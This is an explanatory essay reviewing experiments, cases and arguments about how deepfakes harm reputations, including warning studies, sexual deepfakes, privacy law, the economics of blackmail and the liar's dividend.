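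### What a fake confession does to a verdict

Clark and Lewandowsky tested how a deepfake affects viewers' judgement of the person in it. Their second experiment, with 275 Americans, is the most informative. Participants read about John Carter, a fictional local official, and then watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a genuine video of an actor playing Carter. Others saw a deepfake with the same script and a second actor's face swapped in. A control group saw the genuine video with slot-machine noise covering the confession.

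Before watching the video, participants got no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that someone had identified this video as a deepfake. Afterwards they rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake. The scale ran from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero labelled "impossible to say".

| Video | Warning | Mean guilt rating | Mean rating as a deepfake | Judged him guilty because of the video |
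|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Genuine | General | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82% |
| Genuine | Specific (untrue) | 1.29 | 0.97 | 66% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86% |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47% |
| Control | None | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10% |

Without a warning, the deepfake did as much damage as the genuine video, and participants were no more inclined to call it fake. The specific warning lowered the guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.62, but people who never heard the confession gave a rating of −0.29. The deepfake therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points without the warning and by 0.91 with it, so about 37% of its effect remained.

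The 37% is imprecise because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. The reported statistics imply a margin of about 0.7 points on either side of the 0.91, so anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds of the effect could have survived. The estimate is higher if it is based on the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of the video, rather than on average ratings. That share exceeded the control group's by 76 percentage points when viewers got no warning and by 37 points when they got the specific one, so by this measure about half of the effect survived.

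The people still swayed included some who accepted the warning as well as some who didn't. Forty-seven participants saw the deepfake after one of the two warnings and said afterwards that it was fake. Their mean guilt rating was 0.43, about 30% of the way from the control group's mean to that of the people who had no warning. Twenty-one of the 47 still gave the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty.

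This is the continued influence effect, in which false information keeps shaping people's judgement after they learn it is false. But the damage also depended heavily on belief. The video was identical in every deepfake condition, and telling people it was fake reduced the damage to the average rating by more than half.

The general warning lowered the guilt rating to 0.73, almost as far as the specific warning did, but it didn't make participants any more likely to say that the video was a deepfake. It also lowered the rating for the genuine confession. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that general warnings make people less sure of video in general, and they advise against using them for that reason.

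The other two experiments support the main result but can't reproduce the 37%, because each lacked a comparison needed to calculate it. The first, with 175 Americans, compared the flagged bribery deepfake only with the control video. Guilt ratings averaged 0.87 for the deepfake and −0.40 for the control. Participants who saw the deepfake also rated Carter 1.3 points less suitable for public office on the same scale, so it reduced his perceived suitability about as much as it increased his perceived guilt.

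The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a newer generator and a milder offence. A vegan influencer, also fictional, confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. The guilt rating was 1.04 for the flagged deepfake and 2.00 for the genuine video without a warning, but there was no control group. Half of the 30 people who accepted that the flagged video was fake still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

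Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a "nested fiction" problem in all three experiments. A fictional person appeared in a fictional deepfake, so participants had to decide what was true inside a story. Some may have lost track of what the warning meant within the story, or treated the confession as the storyteller's way of telling them what had happened. They saw no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but they can't rule it out. If it happened, the true surviving effect would be smaller than 37%.

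The explanations also suggest that realism could weaken warnings. Of the 28 people in the second experiment who saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake, 20 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning. People seem to check a warning against what they can see. In the third experiment, which used the newer generator, 60% of the warned viewers accepted that the video was fake, compared with 82% in the second, though the groups were small and differed in other ways. A fake without visible flaws would leave viewers with only the warning to rely on, and many of these participants didn't seem to give it much weight.

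### When the fake shows a witness

Two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, found the same pattern when the person in the video accused someone else. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave participants a briefing on a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. A control group read only the briefing.

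The video made participants more likely to think Whittaker guilty, and a warning that it was probably a deepfake only partly removed this effect. The samples were large enough that these results are unlikely to be due to chance. But Whittaker was also fictional, so the doubt about stories within stories remains.

British participants found the Indian-accented version of the witness more reliable, less likely to be fake and more damaging to Whittaker than the British-accented version. Spearing's team had expected them to trust the Indian-accented witness less. The researchers tentatively suggest that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when they know the accent well. If that is right, the comparison was an unintended and nearly direct test of realism, in which the fake that was harder to detect did more damage to a reputation. The difference was small, though. Accent explained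 about 1% of the variation in guilt scores, compared with about 13% for the warning.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. Discrediting her lowered the guilt ratings, but even combined with the warning, it removed only about half of the effect that the video had when the voiceover introduced her as a doctor and there was no warning.

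Spearing and colleagues explain this as people filling a gap in the story. The briefing describes a crash and a driver who fled, and the only name comes from the fake. Removing that name would leave the story without a culprit, so people keep blaming the person named. This suggests that a victim who can show what really happened will do better than one who can only say the recording is false. But showing what really happened is often impossible when the fake depicts an event that never took place.

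### Politicians whose fakes few people believed

Experiments using deepfakes of real politicians seem to contradict the link between belief and damage. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues showed adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine speech or a deepfake in 2021. More than 3,000 people took part, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

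Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought less of both politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, who had started with the highest opinions of them. A fact-check immediately after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week.

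Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, found something similar among 802 Austrians. Each participant saw one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One version contained a genuine interview clip about Christianity in Europe. The other three claimed that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these supported the claim with the same clip under a false caption, another with a conventional edit of her real words, and the third with a deepfake in which she said almost exactly that.

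Participants rated the deepfake the least credible of the four versions, at 2.37 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.78 for the genuine post. Yet it was the only version that significantly lowered their view of her integrity, from 4.06 to 3.54. The conventional edit was more credible, at 3.28, and misled people about her views at least as much as the deepfake did. It did no clear harm to her reputation.

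*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Viewers found a deepfake with plausible content much more credible than ones with implausible content, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician they depicted.

The less believable fakes in these comparisons may do more harm because of what the politician says in them. A remark outrageous enough to strain belief is also more damaging among the viewers who do believe it. Suppose a plausible fake persuades 60% of viewers that a politician said something mildly embarrassing, and each of them marks the politician down by one point. An outrageous fake persuades only 25%, but each of them marks the politician down by four points. The average loss is 0.6 points for the plausible fake and 1.0 for the outrageous one. If a better generator made the outrageous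 fake more realistic without changing the script, and belief rose from 25% to 50%, the average loss would double to 2.0 points.

Belief in the fake can't explain all of the damage. If it did, a fact-check that reduced belief should have repaired some of the damage, but in the study of Pelosi and Buma it didn't. Weikmann's team also tested whether credibility explained how far the false posts misled people, and found no significant link. The team cites an experiment in which both crude edits and deepfakes could damage a fictitious politician's reputation. Some of the harm apparently comes simply from seeing a person in a degrading or offensive scene, which matters even more when the scene is sexual.

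The politicians in these studies also had protection that most people lack. Viewers already knew Pelosi's views, so they had reason to doubt a speech in which she praised her opponents. Few people know enough about a teacher's or job applicant's private life to reject a fake in the same way. This comparison is an inference, because none of the experiments showed participants a fabricated intimate image of a private person.

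### Whether video persuades more than words

Several experiments suggest that a written lie works as well as a deepfake, in which case better generators would add little to the defamer's power. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) found that people did not consider political fakes with sound and pictures more credible than the same disinformation without them. Weikmann and colleagues cite three earlier experiments that found no significant difference in credibility between political deepfakes and text.

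An Irish experiment gave participants false but plausible stories about two leading politicians as deepfake audio, deepfake video or text alone. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the deepfakes could deceive people, but perhaps no better than plain text. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared text, AI-generated pictures and genuine videos with false descriptions among 982 Americans. Video was more credible than text on the war in Ukraine, but not on the 2014 disappearance of the airliner MH370.

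This is good evidence that people don't automatically believe whatever they see. It is weaker evidence about defamation of private people, because the format of a written news story gives it credibility. Readers are used to learning what politicians said from articles, and they don't expect to see footage. An anonymous message accusing a neighbour of an affair lacks that credibility, so a sceptical reader would first ask for proof, which a fake photograph would seem to provide.

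Anyone could already write a false accusation for free, so if text worked equally well against private people, nobody would have reason to pay for a convincing picture. Words alone are presumably enough for many defamers. Those who add a picture may want to humiliate the target, or may have found that words alone didn't work. The experiments above cannot distinguish between these motives.

### How slowly correction follows

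A warning can help only if viewers see it. In most of these experiments, they saw it before the video or immediately afterwards. Spearing's participants saw the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds. On social media, a label appears beside the post, and people may scroll past it.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels in that position on 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI-generated images that had actually circulated. Across two experiments, labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th. In the first experiment, a label calling the content "manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as one that only identified it as AI-generated.

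The plain "AI-generated" labels had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post. This is a serious weakness for someone trying to clear their name, because people who see a copy without the label get no warning. Watermarks are meant to attach labels more firmly to the image, but any label still depends on someone establishing that the recording is fake, which can take months.

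In January 2024, a recording spread online that seemed to capture the principal of Pikesville High School, in Baltimore County, Maryland, making racist and antisemitic remarks about students and staff. Someone first emailed it to a few employees, and it reached social media within about a day. The school system removed the principal from the building while it investigated. Angry calls poured in, strangers threatened him, and police officers guarded his home.

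His union's representative said almost at once that the recording was an AI fake, but listeners had no quick way to check and, with only audio, no face to examine. The school system could send the principal home without being convinced that the recording was real, because it couldn't leave him in charge of students while there was a fair chance that he had said those things. Someone can therefore be suspended over a recording that people would rate "impossible to say", which counts as zero on Clark and Lewandowsky's scale.

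Baltimore County police announced on 25 April, about 14 weeks after the recording appeared, that it was fake. They had consulted forensic analysts and traced the email account, and they arrested the school's athletic director. According to the police, he had made the recording in retaliation after the principal began looking into his handling of school money. In 2025 he entered an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting school operations, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received a four-month jail sentence. By then the principal was running a different school.

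## Harm when everyone knows the image is fake

Belief in the fake did not explain all the damage in the experiments on politicians, and with sexual images, most of the harm may not depend on belief. When a boy makes a synthetic nude of a classmate, he, the girl and the friends who watched him make it all know it is fake, and she is humiliated anyway. If cases like hers are typical, neither a more realistic image nor a label saying "fake" changes the harm much.

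Whether that follows depends on what realism means. A realistic image may persuade viewers that it is genuine. It may also be vivid, so that watching it feels like watching the person even when the viewer knows it is fake. Footage can have either quality without the other, as with a blurry clip that people believe came from a hidden camera, or a vivid feature film that deceives no one.

An image can identify someone without looking real. The legal scholar Keren-Paz (2025) notes in *Pornographic Deep Fakes* that a cartoon of a naked president identifies the president, though nobody mistakes it for a photograph. If being recognisable were enough to cause the full harm of a deepfake, a face taped onto a magazine nude would have hurt just as much, and AI would have increased the number of victims but not the harm to each one.

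### A video that only its maker sees

Philosophers have tried to isolate what is wrong with making a deepfake by imagining a case without harmful consequences. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) discusses one that Carl Öhman devised in 2020. A woman posts ordinary pictures of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic video of her. His technology guarantees that she will never learn of the video and that nobody else will ever see it, so her reputation is safe and she suffers no distress.

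Öhman offers no data, but he thinks most people would still say the man does something wrong. Yet most people don't condemn private sexual fantasies, and without the consequences it is hard to say how the video differs from a fantasy. Öhman calls this the "pervert's dilemma" because it seems we must either condemn the fantasies or excuse the video.

He resolves the problem by judging the practice instead of the single video. He concludes that the video, taken alone, is no worse than a fantasy. But it belongs to a practice in which men make sexual images of women who never agreed to them, and the practice helps reduce women to sexual objects even though removing any one video would change nothing. This argument doesn't depend on either kind of realism. It plausibly does depend on ease of production, since a practice needs many people who are able to take part.

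Kirkpatrick objects that the video would also wrong a rich, straight, white man, so gender oppression can't be the whole explanation. He compares the maker to a trespasser who crosses someone's land without damaging anything. He argues that people have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice to generate new performances, and the maker overrides that interest. Kirkpatrick admits that this won't persuade anyone who sees nothing wrong with the private video.

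He also exempts drawings, arguing that an artist interprets a person while an algorithm uses the person's own features as raw material. This distinction seems hard to defend, because a skilled painter could make an equally lifelike picture from the same photographs, and anyone who objects to the video would probably find the painting about as bad.

Harris (2021) argues in *Video on demand* that viewers who know a clip is fake may still come to associate the person in it with what it shows. A manager who made a sexual deepfake of a subordinate would be unlikely to believe it, but might see her differently at the next meeting. Harris suggests that this effect partly explains why the video is worse than a fantasy, if watching a scene affects people more than imagining it.

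Vividness therefore matters in Harris's argument, though Harris assumes that video has a stronger effect without demonstrating it. The fake doesn't have to be well made. One of Harris's examples is an obviously edited video of Joe Biden that Donald Trump shared before the 2020 presidential election.

Story and Jenkins, whose 2023 argument Kirkpatrick discusses, found it unclear whether someone who makes a deepfake video and keeps it secure does anything inherently wrong. Keren-Paz would let people make fakes for their own use because he thinks punishing them comes close to punishing fantasy. But if the image got out, even by accident, he would hold the maker liable, much as a reservoir's owner is liable for water that escapes. He adds that merely telling the person depicted that the image exists might justify liability.

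### Once other people see it

De Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that deepfakes are distinctively wrong because they portray people realistically in ways they would object to. Others know us by our face and voice, so manipulating lifelike copies of these interferes with how we come to be known. Deceiving viewers or intending harm can also make a deepfake wrong. But de Ruiter thinks a sexual deepfake would wrong the person in it even if that person were the only one who saw it. The right she proposes covers realistic portrayals even if nobody believes them, though it wouldn't obviously cover a crude cartoon.

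Story and Jenkins propose a right that others not tamper with one's social identity. The relationships people can have depend on what others think of them, so deliberately spreading a false picture of someone takes away some of that person's control over their relationships. They consider deepfakes especially worrying because lifelike representations are hard to doubt, so in their account vividness matters largely through its effect on belief. This fits the warning experiments, in which some viewers accepted that a confession was fake and still held it against the official.

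Kirkpatrick answers with a counterexample in which someone hires a body double to re-enact, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor really performed and published, and then swaps in the actor's face. Viewers learn nothing false about what the actor has done, yet the faker seems to wrong the actor. Kirkpatrick likens this to forging a cheque for exactly the amount the victim owes.

*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes sexual deepfakes as a form of "virtual domination", in which users casually order up a woman's likeness. Because they want a particular woman, such as an actress or an ex-girlfriend, her face has to be recognisable, even if nobody believes that she took part.

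Rini and Cohen also argue that a fake harms people by forcing them to talk about it. They cite a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson spreads a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. He knows nobody will believe it, but he wants to make the man deny it. A video of the same thing could keep reporters asking until the politician held a press conference, which would be humiliating even if every voter accepted the denial. A fake might also force someone to address something true. If a fabricated video showed a gay person coming out when they hadn't done so publicly, they would have to confirm it or lie. Rini and Cohen think it is harder to stay silent about a fake when it is more lifelike.

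Rini and Cohen's third harm depends most on realism, because the victim is the one deceived. They cite an experiment in which participants watched doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Participants signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen imagine an abuser who makes small changes to someone's videos until that person stops trusting their own memory. They call this their most speculative case. A sexual deepfake seems poorly suited to it, since few people would wonder whether they had once made a pornographic film.

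Rini and Cohen concede that rumours and forged letters could already do much of this harm. But they worry that bored teenagers and jilted lovers can now do it too, a concern more about how easy deepfakes are to make than how realistic they are.

### What victims and surveys report

De Ruiter quotes several women from interviews a journalist published in 2019. Kate said that a Photoshopped picture is static and can be obviously unreal, but that seeing her own face react and move made her panic about having no control over it. She also called such videos "horribly believable". Amy feared people might think the woman in the video was really her, and Tina found it "weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be".

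Amy fears what other people will believe. Tina would be just as disgusted if every viewer knew the image was fake, and Kate describes both reactions. Interviews with a handful of women who agreed to talk to a reporter can't show which reaction is more common, but they do show that a more realistic fake can make both worse for the same victim.

In *From Consent to Control*, Stall quotes Breeze Liu, who learned from a friend that someone had put her face on pornographic images. Liu saw the view count as the number of people who had violated her. If each viewer does harm by looking, the damage depends on how far the image spreads, whether or not viewers believe it is real. Realism could still increase the harm indirectly, since people may be more likely to watch and share a convincing fake.

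Surveys show how widely people regard these images as harmful, but they offer less evidence about why. Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, who generally considered deepfake pornography harmful. About 2.2% said they had been victims. In a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child-safety organisation Thorn (2025), 84% thought deepfake nudes harmed the person shown, and about one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

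Brigham and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing Öhman's guess about the secret video by asking 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making such a deepfake without their consent, and opposed sharing it even more, especially if it showed a sexual act. So people object to the making itself, although some may have been thinking of the risk of the image leaking.

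Labelling a deepfake as fake does not seem to remove people's objection to it. Keren-Paz cites an attitude study in which participants considered even labelled deepfakes blameworthy, harmful and deserving of punishment. Because the label tells people that the image is false, their disapproval can't depend entirely on deception. But the participants were judging other people's conduct, and their disapproval doesn't measure how much a victim suffers.

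Keren-Paz also points to older psychological work on innuendo, in which readers thought about as badly of a woman after reading that she did not slap her little brother as after reading that she did. In a more recent study, people judged a target more harshly after satire than after direct criticism. Both findings suggest that reputations suffer from statements nobody takes literally, as Harris's account of associations would predict, though neither study used sexual images.

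*Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) describes a growing body of work that locates the central harm in making and circulating the images without consent, not in deceiving viewers. The evidence above supports the claim that deception isn't necessary for harm. It doesn't show that deception adds little harm, because none of these studies compared a sexual fake that people believed with the same fake after they learned it was fake.

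None of them held viewers' knowledge constant while varying the fake's quality, which would test the effect of vividness directly. That effect matters for blackmail because it could increase the damage even if no more viewers were fooled. In the earlier example, if a more vivid version of the crude fake raised d, the harm from a known fake, from $2,000 to $6,000, the expected damage would rise from $2,800 to $6,400.

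### Frightening people into silence

In 2018, a pornographic deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist and critic of her government, went viral. Strangers sent her abuse and asked what she charged for sex. She went to hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety. She said that afterwards she censored herself "quite a bit out of necessity".

Keren-Paz treats this as evidence that a known fake can do serious harm, because Ayyub could tell that the body wasn't hers. But the victim of a deepfake nearly always knows that it is fake. The argument depends on whether the people harassing her believed the video, and we can't tell that from their messages. Some may have believed it, while others may have just used it to hurt her. The campaign worked either way, because it only had to show her what would happen to her if she spoke out.

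Belief probably played a larger part in the harm to Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland. In April 2022, weeks before an election, people shared a sexual video on WhatsApp that supposedly showed her. She has said that a man approached her in the street and asked for a sex act. She kept her seat by 14 votes. A candidate in her position faces the choice Rini and Cohen describe, because a denial tells more people about the video and silence may look like an admission. She also had only weeks to persuade anyone that the video was fake.

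Members of the South Korean Telegram groups that journalists exposed in 2024 understood that the images were fake, since they supplied photographs of women they knew and asked for deepfakes of them. *My body is not your Porn* explains that Koreans call this "peer humiliation", and that perpetrators attach the victim's name, school or workplace, and sometimes her home address. Some rooms admitted only people who could prove they belonged to the same institution as the victims, for instance with a graduation photo.

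One room, apparently run for soldiers, required applicants to submit their service records and prove that they had sent a sexually harassing message to a female soldier they didn't know, chosen by the administrators. Members called female soldiers "military supplies". The entry test shows how little the group depended on deception. It made each new member take part in the abuse, which bound him to the others, and it subjected a real woman to harassment before anyone had made an image of her.

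Realism still mattered outside the group. A relative or employer who receives a picture with the victim's real name and school attached may not know it is fake, so an image the group shared as a joke can become defamation when someone forwards it.

The groups also frightened women who didn't know whether images of them were being shared there. Reports identified victims in more than 500 schools, including teachers and middle school students. A woman can't easily check a closed chat room, and victims can't find out whether a bot has kept their photographs or will use them again. Thousands of women protested in Seoul that September, demanding punishment for those who make, distribute or view such images.

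Victims who ask for help don't always get it. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Commenters offered support, but some played down the harm or were more interested in the technology. A victim who expects that reaction has another reason not to ask for help.

Little is known about how many people give up a job, leave school or withdraw from politics because of a deepfake. Ayyub continued to work but said less. A 2015 concert poster depicted the Israeli politician Ayelet Shaked half undressed, and she became a minister a few months later. Keren-Paz thinks the poster didn't hurt her career but considers her case unusual, partly because no wave of harassment followed. Individual cases can't give a rate, and people who withdraw quietly or ignore a fake and carry on rarely become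 case studies.

### Privacy and the parody objection

Keren-Paz starts with intimate fakes that appear real. He says anyone who distributes such a fake of an identifiable person should be liable for breach of privacy. One objection is that a fake discloses nothing, because the body in it isn't the victim's. Keren-Paz replies by analogy that if a gene is private, so is every variant of it. Likewise, he argues, if someone's naked body is private, so is every purported picture of it, accurate or not.

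He prefers privacy to defamation for practical reasons as well. A defamation claim can depend on whether the damaging statement is true, which forces the victim to discuss in court what they wanted to keep private. It can also require them to argue that the image would make right-thinking people think less of them. A teenager from a strict religious family who was outed as gay, truthfully or not, would have to argue about his sexuality in front of the people he most wanted to keep it from. In England, victims also have more time to bring a privacy claim and can get an early injunction more easily.

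Liability is harder to justify when the fake is obvious, and Keren-Paz extends it to such images only "somewhat provisionally". The main objection is that they are parody. An image that nobody takes as fact expresses an opinion, and democracies have good reason to allow crude opinions about politicians. English defamation law has tended to support this view. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers*, two television actors sued over pictures that showed their faces on other people's naked bodies. They lost because the accompanying article made clear that the pictures were fake.

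Keren-Paz answers that an opinion can still intrude on something private, as he thinks the Shaked poster did. The poster showed her wearing an armband with a design resembling a swastika, which he finds vile but fair because it comments on her politics. He objects to her state of undress because it had nothing to do with anything she had said or done, and he thinks people use that kind of attack mainly against women. By the same reasoning, he would allow a naked picture of Donald Trump because he considers it relevant to Trump's treatment of women.

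This test asks judges to decide which sexual jokes about politicians are relevant, and they will sometimes get it wrong. Keren-Paz is less sure what should happen if Shaked had publicly shamed women for sleeping with foreigners and a cartoonist had responded by drawing her with aliens. The decision is much easier when the target is a private person, such as a classmate or colleague, because a naked image of them is seldom a comment on anything. If courts accepted his argument, someone who posted a sexual deepfake of a private person could no longer escape liability by captioning it as fake.

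## Whether common fakes weaken blackmail

If anyone can fake a compromising image of anyone else, even a genuine one proves little and gives a blackmailer less to threaten with. Some people therefore expect deepfakes to make blackmail harder in the long run. This idea is sometimes called "blackmail inflation", a name Peter Limberg gave to a podcast episode in May 2020. Fakes would devalue real compromising material much as counterfeit money devalues real money.

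Johnson (2022) makes the argument most plainly in *Implications of Synthetic Media*. Johnson at first expected deepfakes to help blackmailers, but then decided that blackmail with recordings would "become impossible because the victim can always plausibly deny it". Johnson also suspects that people will send more nude pictures, since they could deny that any leaked ones were real. *In Defense of Deep Fakes*, an essay from the investment firm Slow Ventures, describes the technology as critical to cheap and effective privacy and argues that everyone should have it, not just a few powerful institutions. The economist Tyler Cowen had already suggested in Marginal Revolution's *Seven lessons about blackmail* (2019) that fears of blackmail with deepfakes might be overblown.

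In August 2025, commenters on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *The “Incriminating Video” Scam* (2025) disagreed about whether common fakes weaken blackmail. One predicted that such scams will die out once nobody can tell fakes from real footage. Another had written, "Of course you'll claim it's fake, but who wouldn't?" If guilty and innocent people both deny an image, a viewer can't use the denial to tell them apart, and should instead consider how often convincing images of innocent people turn up.

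### How belief falls as fakes spread

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone did a compromising thing, and a 10% chance that an image would surface if they had. Let e be the chance that an image just as convincing surfaces about a person who didn't do it. A viewer who sees an image should then believe that the person did it with probability

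(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × e).

In an example group of 10,000 people, 500 did it and 9,500 didn't. Images surface of 50 of the 500. The number of innocent people with an image depends on e.

| Chance of a fake surfacing (e) | People shown who did it | People shown who didn't | Belief after seeing an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | about 1 | 98% |
| 1% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 10% | 50 | 950 | 5% |

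At 10%, an image is equally likely to surface whether the person is innocent or guilty, so seeing it leaves the viewer's estimate of guilt at 5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but blackmail could still continue. In the earlier example of a victim deciding whether to pay, the image did $10,000 of damage if believed and $2,000 if not, and paying lowered the chance of release by 20 percentage points. If the audience's belief falls from 98% to 34% and then to 5%, the most that victim should pay falls from about $1,970 to $950 and then to $480. The blackmailer loses three-quarters of the price but could make it up by threatening about four times as many people, which is easy at 10 cents an image. Individual blackmailers also have no reason to make fewer fakes, because one person's fakes barely change how common fakes are.

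It is hard to say how large e is now. For belief to fall to one half, convincing fakes of about one in 190 innocent people would have to surface. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and putting that figure into the formula gives a belief of only 19%. But the survey counted fakes of any quality, including ones that never left a group chat, while e covers only those that reach this viewer and look real. The value of e also differs from person to person, since a viewer has more reason to suspect a fake of a famous actress than of a middle-aged accountant.

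### What viewers know and what they care about

The argument requires viewers to know roughly how common fakes are. Most people at least know that fakes exist. In surveys for *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), 22% of Americans surveyed in February 2021 had not heard of deepfakes, compared with 8% of another sample in November 2022. But knowing that fakes exist is far from knowing how common they are. When Lewis and colleagues warned viewers that there was a fake among their Tom Cruise clips, the viewers became more suspicious but often suspected the wrong clip.

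The right value of e also depends on what comes with the image. Johnson concedes that outsiders can't be sure about an image "without more context", and an extorter with a genuine image often has plenty of context. Suppose fakes are so common that e is 10%, but the extorter also has a long message history of a kind that accompanies every genuine image and only one fake in a hundred. Seeing that history raises the viewer's belief from 5% back up to 84%. This advantage may shrink, since a good enough forger could fabricate the messages too, but the forger would have to get the details of the victim's life right.

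Viewers must also act on the odds once they know them, but some people who accepted that the bribery confession was fake still held it against the official.

Russia and other post-Soviet states offer a rough test on a larger scale. People there have long had reason to distrust what they hear, yet compromising material, or kompromat, is still an ordinary political weapon. *Kompromat used to be a KGB tool in the Soviet Union*, a political scientist's article in Good Authority, describes citizens of authoritarian states as constantly uncertain about any information, and blackmail as routine. If general distrust were enough to make compromising material worthless, politicians in these countries would presumably have stopped using it. The comparison is imperfect because these governments control the main media, so rumours are almost impossible to check. Sorell (*Deepfakes and political misinformation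 in US elections*, 2022) is more sceptical about the power of deepfakes in democracies with sophisticated mass media.

The argument fails most clearly where viewers don't care whether the image is real. A sexual fake can humiliate someone in front of people who all know it is fake. In Canadian parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness asked why a nude image of a woman damages her reputation at all, and pointed to how society responds to women's sexuality. If that response causes the harm, more fakes won't remove the harm unless they also change the response. They might change it if nude images of everyone became so ordinary that nobody cared, but this would lower d, the harm from a known fake, which doesn't depend on Bayes' rule.

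Even viewers who care only about the truth may act on suspicion, as the school system did when it sent the Pikesville principal home during its investigation.

The threat loses its force only if the victim also expects others not to believe the material. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) expected blackmail with fakes to work even on people with little to hide, because these victims may reasonably doubt that they could debunk a fake convincingly or that the correction would spread fast enough.

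### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron were more worried about people who would benefit from disbelief. They used the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This gain grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so campaigns that teach people to doubt recordings also help anyone who wants to disown a real one. A liar could also fake a recording that seems to contradict the accusation, though Chesney and Citron considered this risky for anyone under close scrutiny.

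Blackmail inflation and the liar's dividend work the same way. A person in a genuine recording says it is fake, and the audience can't rule that out. Experiments on politicians who lie in this way are therefore the closest evidence on whether blackmail victims could credibly deny a real image.

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two experiments, some people watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript. Some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version stressed uncertainty about what is real, and another blamed opponents and appealed to supporters.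 The control group read no statement from the politician.

The table gives the gain in support for the politician in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Experiment | False denial | Gain after text | Gain after video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Uncertainty | 0.19 | Not significant |
| February 2021 | Blaming opponents | 0.15 | Not significant |
| November 2022 | Uncertainty | 0.24 | Not significant |
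| November 2022 | Blaming opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The lie worked well after text. In the first experiment, it cut the share of people who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. It mostly failed after video, probably because people found it harder to believe that someone had faked what they had just watched. The wording may explain part of the difference, since calling a video a deepfake implies that someone took the trouble to make one.

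The one success with video came in the later experiment, when more people had heard of deepfakes. But that experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and the version that succeeded was the one that blamed opponents. The version that relied on uncertainty, which is much closer to what the blackmail argument predicts, had no significant effect with video in either experiment.

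The experiments also don't show how much of the dividend comes from modern fakery. In a text-only comparison, claiming misinformation beat apologising by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat a plain denial, which politicians used long before deepfakes, by only 0.06, which could be chance. In another experiment, the gain disappeared when participants read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim.

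Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that video resists such lies. Participants in the study by Schiff's team were somewhat familiar with about half of the clips, and may have trusted those clips more for that reason. In early 2024, Grohmann's team showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

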